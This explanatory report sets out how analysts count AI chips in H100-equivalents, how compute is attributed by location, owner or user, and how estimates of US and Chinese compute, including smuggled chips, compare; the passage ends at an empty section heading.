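# National compute and lab compute as measures of which country leads in AI

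## What does it mean to say that one country leads in AI compute?

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips in data centres to train and run AI models. Governments, companies and researchers use it as a measure of strength in AI. A country leads in AI compute if it has more of this capacity than any other, but that depends on which chips are counted as its own. Some analysts count every AI chip inside a country's borders. Others count the chips its companies own, or only those its most advanced AI developers use. A chip can sit in one country, belong to a company from another and do work for a customer in a third, so these methods give different totals and can put different countries ahead. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China.

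### What the chips do

AI chips are processors built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. The chips are used for training, research experiments and inference.

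Training produces a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. The chips run examples through the model, compare its output with the desired output, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over a vast amount of text and other data. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to house them close together on a fast network.

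Before a developer commits to a run on that scale, its researchers test ideas on smaller runs, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending on compute for research and development. At all three, the runs that produced released models accounted for less than half of that spending.

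Inference means running a finished model for users. Every answer uses computation, and a developer can run many copies of a model at once, so the number of chips needed grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. A developer can also use inference to make a model more capable, by letting it reason longer before it answers or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on AI regulation, notes that such methods sometimes use as much compute as a small training run, and concludes that training compute alone no longer determines what the best models can do.

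The companies that matter most here are frontier labs and hyperscalers. A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable general AI models. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centres. The term covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle. Google and Meta have their own frontier labs, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from hyperscalers and other cloud companies.

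### Why governments count chips

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the input on which a government can act most effectively. Large clusters of chips draw so much power that outsiders can detect them. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep others from using it, whereas a dataset or an algorithm is easy to copy. Chips have rated speeds, so their computing power is easy to add up. Very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

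The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the restrictions repeatedly. In one revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the US export-control agency switched from presuming it would refuse licences for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to reviewing applications case by case. Governments were slower to measure their own compute. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* reported that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity.

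Compute is a proxy for AI strength, and Sastry and colleagues themselves say that it does not determine capability alone. The case for the proxy rests on a regularity: a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers put more compute into training it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough way to include inference as well, namely a weighted sum of logarithms:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

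The weights a and b set how much each kind of compute contributes. Because of the logarithms, multiplying training compute by ten adds the same amount to capability however much compute the developer started with, so having ten times as many chips probably won't make a country's models ten times as good.

But it could run about ten times as many copies of them. RAND's commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) bases its argument on this difference, treating AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends directly on a country's compute. It compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot make many units or try out many designs. On this view, a country with far less compute can still produce a model as good as its rival's, since even the rival's companies spend only a fraction of their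 compute on training frontier models. But it would lack the capacity to support many frontier developers and to put AI to work across its economy.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ widely in speed, so a plain tally of them would mislead. Most recent counts convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. The conversion uses each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, which are calculations on numbers stored in only eight binary digits. AI models tolerate such coarse numbers well. The H100's specification is 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, and the formula is:

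H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ those of an H100)

In Epoch AI's example, Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead. The unit measures peak arithmetic speed but not memory or software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

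H100e measures capacity, meaning how fast chips can compute. Laws that regulate large models usually refer instead to a total amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has a threshold of 10^25 operations used in training. At their full rated 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would perform that many operations in just under six days. Real training is much slower. For its study of the Chinese companies, Epoch AI assumed that the main stage of training achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's 16-bit peak, which for the H100 is half the 8-bit figure. At that rate, the same chips would need roughly five to eleven weeks.

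### Owner, operator and user

A data centre near New Carlisle, Indiana, is full of Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists Amazon as the owner of the chips and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as their user. The site is part of a larger project, Project Rainier, which PPC Land describes as part of Amazon's cloud service, through which customers rent computers remotely, so Amazon is also the data centre's operator. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of the project's chips were doing inference in October 2025.

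Anthropic uses chips in the United States that Amazon owns. Both companies are American, so the national total is the same whether chips are counted by owner, user or location. A ranking of companies changes a lot, because the chips count towards Amazon's total if they are assigned by owner and Anthropic's if they are assigned by user. In other cases, the owner, operator and user are from different countries. If an American company owned chips in a Malaysian data centre, a Malaysian firm ran the building and a Chinese company rented the chips, all three countries would have some claim to the same hardware.

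None of these roles is precisely defined. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, because joint ventures and outside investors hold a stake in some data centres that carry a technology company's name. Use is even harder to define. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models through their own cloud services, and the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI calls it debatable whether the chips running those services count as the lab's. The lab earns money from these chips but may be unable to switch them to research.

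A parent company's chip total is a poor guide to how much compute its AI lab can use. Google rents some of its chips to other firms and runs its own products on others, and Google DeepMind has no access to either group. Meta needs many chips to select the posts and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists smaller language model developers, biology, robotics and image generation among the likely uses of compute outside the frontier labs. Chips used for any of these purposes belong in a national total but should be left out of a count of frontier labs' compute.

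### Five counting rules

| Chips counted for a country | Question the count answers |
|---|---|
| Chips on its soil | How much AI hardware lies within reach of its government and its power grid? |
| Chips its companies own | How much AI hardware do its companies hold, at home and abroad? |
| Chips its companies can use | How much AI work can its companies get done, including on rented chips abroad? |
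| Chips its leading labs use | How much compute goes into developing and running its most capable models? |
| Chips its largest single project uses | How much compute can it put behind one effort? |

Counting compute by location suits questions about infrastructure. The OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* groups the major cloud providers' data centres by location, regardless of owner. The import database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collection tracks chip imports through customs records and adds what countries produce for themselves.

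Counts by ownership assign chips to the home country of the company that owns them. Epoch AI, for example, groups together the chips sold to companies based in China. American export law treats companies in a similar way. Quartz (2026) reported official guidance that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if it operates in a country such as Malaysia.

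ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead counts the chips that Chinese companies can use, both inside China and remotely abroad. This comes closer to measuring the work a country's companies can do, but adding up different countries' totals can count some chips twice. As ChinaTalk points out, American customers could presumably rent some of the same foreign chips.

The remaining rules count only the compute of the largest labs or projects. Epoch AI publishes estimates for the largest American labs because, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), growth in compute for frontier training and research is a crucial ingredient in the improvement of AI. An analyst who expects one project to pull ahead of all others will care most about the largest project. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that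 China will unify its compute in a single national effort while several American companies keep competing with one another. In that case, the size of each country's biggest project could matter more than its total compute.

### Two invented countries

Suppose country A has 100 identical chips and country B has 30. Each country's chips are located there, owned by domestic companies and used by domestic labs, so counting by location, ownership or access gives the same totals. A leads under all three rules, and its lead ratio, meaning the leading country's compute divided by the other's under the same rule, is 100/30, or 3.3.

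A has ten labs with ten chips each, while B has a single lab with all 30. If we compare the largest project in each country, B leads by 30 to 10, a lead ratio of 3 in the opposite direction from the national totals, because B's lab holds all of its country's chips and A's largest lab holds only a tenth. If we instead add up the chips held by each country's leading labs, the result depends on how many labs the analyst includes. With one lab from each country B leads, with up to three from each the countries tie at 30 chips, and with all the labs A leads again.

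If a training run needs 300 chip-months of work, and the work divides perfectly among chips, B's lab finishes it in ten months, while any one of A's labs needs thirty. But if each chip can serve a thousand users once the models are finished, A can serve 100,000 people and B only 30,000. A can also run more experiments in total, though ten rival labs that keep their results secret will repeat some of each other's work.

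People in the press and in policy debates sometimes compare the chips in one country's largest lab with all the chips in the other country. Here, that would mean comparing the ten chips in A's largest lab with B's thirty. This can show whether one company has as much compute as a whole country, but it can't give a lead ratio because it counts one lab's chips on one side and a whole country's on the other.

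A is weak in the training race only because of how its chips are divided. If its government pooled all 100 chips for one project, or its labs agreed to do so, the training run would take three months and A would lead under every rule.

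## How is the world's stock of AI chips counted and divided among owners?

Nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips. Most chipmakers don't publish how many they sell, and the largest buyers rarely disclose how many they own, so analysts estimate both. One method is to estimate the number of chips sold from chipmakers' revenue, then divide those chips among the buyers. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* and its companion database of chip owners both use this method. The other is to find individual data centres and add up the chips in each. Both methods show the United States far ahead of China, but their estimates of the gap differ.

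### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute. The company reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, with computing hardware separate from networking equipment. Computing brought in $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. From this, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales database subtracts a small amount for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using Nvidia executives' statements about sales of each generation. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to get the number of chips, then converts that number to H100e.

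In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, then its newest generation of chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, which implies that Nvidia sold roughly 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Each one counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the total is 650,000 to 830,000 H100e.

The prices are the weakest part of this estimate. Press reports put the H100 at $20,000 to $40,000, often without specifying whether that is for the chip alone or its share of a complete server. But the results can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, a modest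 error compared with those for other chipmakers.

Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google designs them for itself and, until recently, did not sell them. It buys them from Broadcom, which handles part of the design and arranges production. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI hardware in 2025. Custom processors brought in about 65% of that, and Google probably accounted for around 90% of the custom processors, so it spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs. There is no public price to divide this by. Epoch AI instead adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

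price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin and $2,000 at a 50% margin, so assuming the lower margin raises the estimated number of chips by a quarter for a given revenue. The mix of old and new TPUs matters even more. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a revision that assumed lower margins and a faster start to production of advanced TPUs. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated compute by 36%.

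Such estimates can be far off, as the one for Amazon's Trainium2 was. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the number of these chips in use at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of two to three million. Satellite images and Amazon's own statements suggested that two large campuses Amazon had built for Anthropic held about 1.3 million, and the researchers guessed that this was about half the total. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that the total was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure. Since a Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, the correction removed roughly 700,000 H100e, which was a large part of Amazon's holdings but less than 4% of the world total.

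Epoch AI relies on outside analysts' estimates for Huawei. In most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

### From chips to owners

Custom chips are simple to assign. For the period up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership database assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign because many customers buy them through server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, and Nvidia doesn't name these intermediaries or the final owners in its accounts.

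Nvidia says its largest cloud and internet customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. The research firm Omdia, for instance, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Epoch AI combines such figures and compares them with each company's capital spending. Analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised Meta's 2025 share to about 13%. It estimates Microsoft's share at 21%, Amazon's and Google's at about 9% each, and Oracle's at 7 to 8%.

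A share of revenue still isn't quite a share of chips, because the biggest buyers pay less. If they have a share h of the market and receive a discount d, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10%, they get 3 to 6% more chips than their spending suggests.

These inputs are all uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each price, share and sales figure from its plausible range, calculates how much each company owns, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI publishes the median result as its estimate, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

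One company can be ahead of another even when their intervals overlap, because the same unknowns affect both. Suppose Nvidia sold between 8 and 12 million chips, of which company A bought 21% and company B 18%. A then has 1.7 to 2.5 million and B has 1.4 to 2.2 million. The ranges overlap, but A is ahead in every case because a higher total raises both counts. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the ownership data warns readers about this. The total for American hyperscalers is also more certain than the figure for any one of them, because errors in the individual figures can cancel out. Nvidia's statements establish the combined share of its biggest customers fairly well, so if Amazon bought more than Epoch AI estimates, the others probably bought less. This helps less in the comparison with China, since estimates of Huawei's output and of Nvidia's China-only models come from separate evidence, and an error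 in either directly changes the lead ratio.

### Who owned what at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 total roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). According to its ownership data, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own 71% of the world's compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The table combines these figures with the estimates for individual companies. The figures for groups of companies were partly calculated by subtraction.

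| Owner | Million H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | about 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 | about 11% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 7 | about 35% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | about 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | about 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | just over 1 | just over 5% |
| All others | about 3 | about 16% |

Google holds its position because of its own chips, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), TPUs supply almost 4 million (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) of Google's 5 million H100e. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX.

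All the companies named in the table are American. Together they own about 15.6 million H100e, or 78% of the world total. The full American share is higher because some of the other owners are American too. Not all of them can be American, because about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the United States support, and Epoch AI believes that companies based outside the United States own many of these projects. By ownership, the United States leads China by at least 14 to 1, excluding smuggled chips.

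Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that quarterly additions to the stock had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. About four million H100e were added in the last quarter of 2025, so at that pace total sales would have come close to 40 million by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter. Google no longer buys all the TPUs, as Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to receive 10 to 20% of the TPUs produced in 2026 if analysts' production forecasts held.

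### Counting data centres one by one

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, took the second approach and listed more than 500 AI supercomputers. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on a single campus that, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. They found candidates through automated web searches, company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and records of large training runs. For each one, they looked up the number and type of chips, the starting date, the owner and the location.

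Each entry in a list like this is a particular installation that other researchers can check. Its location is usually known, whereas Nvidia's revenue doesn't show where a chip ended up. The analysis also used only systems that the researchers could confirm as operational, so most of the chips had to be running.

But Pilz and colleagues estimate that the list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes about half of Meta's AI supercomputers by performance and none of Apple's. TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but the list has few of them because Google seldom publicises where it installs them. A single system can also make up a large share of a country's total. The largest on the list, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 H100-class chips in March 2025, almost a quarter of the American total in H100e.

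In March 2025, about 75% of the performance on the list was located in the United States and about 15% in China. China's share had risen from about 20% in 2019 to 40% by the start of 2022, but the researchers could not tell whether that rise was real or came from gaps in their data. They still consider the split between countries broadly representative because they could check it against other sources. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using similar data through July 2025, were more cautious about China, including only verified Chinese systems and advising readers to treat the figures as lower bounds.

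### Why the results differ

| Count | United States | China | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility list by location, 16-bit speed, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Same list in H100e | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |
| Estimated sales by owner in H100e, end of 2025 | at least 78% | just over 5% | at least 14 |
| Customs and production data by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 |

The first two rows describe the same machines. Pilz and colleagues calculated the percentages from each chip's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, while H100e uses 8-bit speed where a chip supports it. A chip that can't do 8-bit arithmetic gets only half as much credit in H100e as its 16-bit speed would earn it, and China's listed systems probably contain more of these chips. The choice of unit alone therefore moves the lead ratio from 5 to 7.7. (The paper itself says "almost 9 times", but its totals don't support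 that.)

The gap is wider still because the facility list ends at the start of March 2025, while the chip estimate runs to the end of that year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, so roughly half of the chips in the estimate had not yet been sold when the list closed. In April, the United States blocked exports of the H20, the main chip that Nvidia was then selling to China. Official Nvidia sales to China stopped while American companies kept buying Blackwells for the rest of the year, and China's share of the world total fell.

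Whether chips are counted by owner or by location also matters, since American hyperscalers run data centres in many countries. The last row of the table, from the import database that Epoch AI released in October 2026, helps to separate this effect from that of timing. The database places 72% of compute since 2022 in the United States. That is close to the facility list's 75% and below the American share by ownership, as one would expect if American companies keep some of their chips abroad.

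The database also gives China about twice the share that the ownership data do. Smuggling could explain much of this gap, since adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's ownership share to 8–9%.

It is harder to tell how the facility list's gaps affect its lead ratio, because omitting most TPUs understates the United States' total while secrecy about Chinese data centres understates China's. The ownership estimates are the better guide to national totals because they cover far more of the market. The facility list is more useful for studying particular sites, such as the size and power needs of the largest ones.

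### Sold chips and working chips

Sales estimates include many chips that are not yet running. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The eventual owner must then receive the servers and install them in a building with enough power. To illustrate the effect, Epoch AI assumes that every chip starts running a fixed time after its sale. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be in operation by then. If it is two quarters, 12 million would be.

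CoreWeave's public filings suggest that 12 million is too pessimistic. In May 2025 the company reported that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it was putting large batches of chips to work within weeks of getting access to a finished data centre. Epoch AI estimates from CoreWeave's reported power capacity that it had about 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025 and another 71,000 or so, about 8% of its total, waiting for power. By comparison, a one-quarter delay would idle 20% of the world's stock. However, CoreWeave's figures leave out the time that chips spend with server assemblers before they reach the company.

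The delay affects the lead ratio less than the total. If it is the same everywhere, it removes the latest purchases from each country's count. American companies have been growing faster than Chinese ones, so this removes a somewhat larger share of their chips, and the American lead in working chips is a little smaller than the lead in sold chips. A shortage of power or building space in one country would have a larger effect, because its chips would sit unused longer than the other country's.

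Retired chips are a smaller problem. Epoch AI does not subtract them, and AI chips probably last three to six years, but sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly affect the total. The stock tripled in 2025, and the amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024, so chips sold before 2024 made up less than a tenth of the stock at the end of 2025.

Joint ventures add more uncertainty to the figures for each owner than to the national totals. Outside investors own part of xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, but Epoch AI credits all of it to xAI. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying the chips, two other companies own or part-own the site, and OpenAI, the main user, appears to own none of it. Dividing such projects by financial stake would change the American total only by the share that foreign investors hold.

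The database's ownership data also entirely omit the AI chips designed by Meta and Microsoft, which are far fewer than those designed by Google and Amazon. They leave out chips from Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei as well.

### How well does the H100-equivalent measure a chip?

Epoch AI considers the conversion to H100e most accurate for training, because arithmetic speed usually limits a training run. Inference is often limited by memory speed instead. To produce each piece of an answer, a chip has to read a large part of the model's weights from memory, and it may spend more time waiting for data than calculating. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can therefore do much better at inference than its H100e rating suggests.

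Nvidia's H20 is such a chip. IFP, an American think tank, describes it as a downgraded Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. Those controls mainly limited arithmetic speed, so Nvidia reduced it and kept the fast memory. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's rate. But it has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes compared with 80) and reads it faster (4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35).

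Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. That many H20s equal 150,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, about 570,000 in rated power draw (400 watts for each H20 and 700 for each H100), and 1.2 million in memory speed. Arithmetic speed is the right measure for estimating how much training the chips could support, but memory speed is probably a better one for serving models to users.

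The same problem affects China's national share. Europe 2031, a scenario whose compute forecast builds on that of AI 2027, uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put China's share at 11.5% by power draw, but about 5% in H100e. It attributes the gap to the lower energy efficiency of the hardware in China. Gigawatts are useful for planning an electricity grid, but they overstate how much computing China can do, because less efficient chips use more power for the same amount of computation. The H20 complicates this interpretation. It also needs more power per operation than an H100, but in inference some of that power supports memory speed, which H100e doesn't measure.

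In April 2025, AI 2027 called arithmetic performance a strong proxy for inference compute as well as for training. Researchers have since tried to measure inference more directly. Epoch AI has estimated the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped, which is the combined speed at which they can read from memory. Its newer Inference Performance Index also accounts for communication between chips. Epoch AI reports that, on this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

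For that to happen, the chips added during the year must have been much better at running agents, per H100e, than those already in use. Nvidia's newest chips go almost entirely to buyers outside China, so a count based on inference would give more weight to China's H20s but also to American companies' latest purchases. The American lead could be smaller or larger than it is in H100e.

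## How much AI compute does China have?

Epoch AI's figure for Chinese owners at the end of 2025 is just over 1 million H100e, but it leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers and chips rented abroad. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published two fuller estimates. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that China could have obtained from each source. Nick Corvino estimated how much work Chinese AI services and developers do, then calculated how many chips that work would need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The Chinese government's figure comes to about 1.6 million.

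### Counting chips by source

| Source in Zakaria's count | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

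Legal imports are the easiest to estimate, because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first American controls in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with about the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower connections to other chips to stay within the rules. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before the United States restricted those too. By April 2025, Nvidia had sold almost 1.5 million units of its next model for China, the H20. That is 13 times the number of H800s but less than twice their total compute, measured in H100e.

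Huawei's Ascend chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the third row. Nine smaller Chinese designers supplied the remaining 200,000 or so. The largest of them, Alibaba's T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but each has only about 15% of an H100's speed. Zakaria left out the smallest manufacturers because their chips' specifications are unknown.

Legal imports and Huawei's chips together come to 1.16 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's total for Chinese owners. This agreement doesn't confirm either count, since Zakaria took most of the Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI.

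Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute by rated speed, but this holds only for official sales. In Zakaria's count, smuggled chips bring Nvidia's total to about 890,000 H100 equivalents, ahead of Huawei's 700,000. Huawei's chips may also deliver less of their rated speed in practice. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still did most of its inference on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model.

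The chips inside China add up to 1.8 million H100e. The rented chips are the least certain part of the count. Zakaria estimated them with a simulation based on known projects abroad and an allowance for undiscovered ones.

His 90% range for the total is wider than the evidence requires. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four lower bounds (1.75 million) and the four upper bounds (4.8 million). China would have 4.8 million only if he had badly underestimated all four sources at once. Unless the errors tend to go in the same direction, a true 90% range would be narrower.

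### Estimating smuggling

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling separately at each of these two stages and combines the estimates.

For the first estimate, the researchers used indictments and press investigations to list alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The list covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Nine-tenths of this compute comes from the Supermicro case, with 141,000 H100e, and a case involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, with 111,000.

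Some of these chips may never have reached China, and courts have yet to rule on many of the allegations. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites. On the other hand, investigators surely miss some smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that they detect about 25% of it, with a plausible range of 10 to 80%. The calculation is roughly:

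smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share detected

If half of the alleged compute reached China, smugglers would have moved about 560,000 H100e in all at a detection rate of 25%, 1.4 million at 10%, and 176,000 at 80%. Epoch AI varies all of these inputs in a simulation and gets a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. The 25% estimate comes partly from studies of tax evasion, where the rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. The researchers expect the detection rate for chip smuggling to be higher than for drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments.

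The second estimate starts with dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters can find these dealers because they want customers, and in the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Some sold dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by each dealer's annual sales, which it puts at about 200 to 12,000 chips. It allows for larger sales from April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20 and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. It then adds chips that never pass through dealers, which are probably about 18% of the total. The result is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

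Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from both distributions, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, the median is closer to the higher estimate because both distributions have long upper tails, and one very high draw can pull up an average. By this estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the compute inside China.

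This is higher than two earlier estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Zakaria used that estimate as the starting point for his own simulation of 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversion for the CNAS figure.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
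|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS's and ChinaTalk's figures for 2024 differ because Zakaria counted all of the roughly 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as H100s. CNAS had assumed that about a third were A100s, which are less than a third as fast as H100s. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54% higher in compute, because Epoch AI believes about half of the chips in its estimate were Blackwells.

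The estimates overlap, but they share sources and methods, so they are not independent. Epoch AI, for example, modelled its resale calculation on CNAS's. All of the estimates are also sensitive to individual cases. The announcement of the Supermicro charges raised Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Nvidia has since visited more warehouses and said that it had found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, removing Megaspeed from Epoch AI's list of alleged cases would cut the list's total compute by almost 40%. But Grunewald also cites a report in *The Information*, based on two sources, that a single intermediary helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more than all the chips on Epoch AI's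 list, though some of the 240,000 may have come from Megaspeed.

Customs records provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on detected cases. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, and they cost as much per H100e as those in the Supermicro case, this route alone would account for about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

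The same kind of data suggests much more smuggling in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade that year. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it ships the product first. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far above the price of ordinary ones. *No Red Flags* estimates that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 700 watts per chip, that much power would run about 2.1 million H100s, or perhaps half as many if the figure includes cooling and other equipment. Both numbers are well above Epoch AI's median, though they include most of another year.

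Only a small part of this trade has been directly documented. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, but it examined only six months of government records and counted only chips named in them.

### Working back from demand

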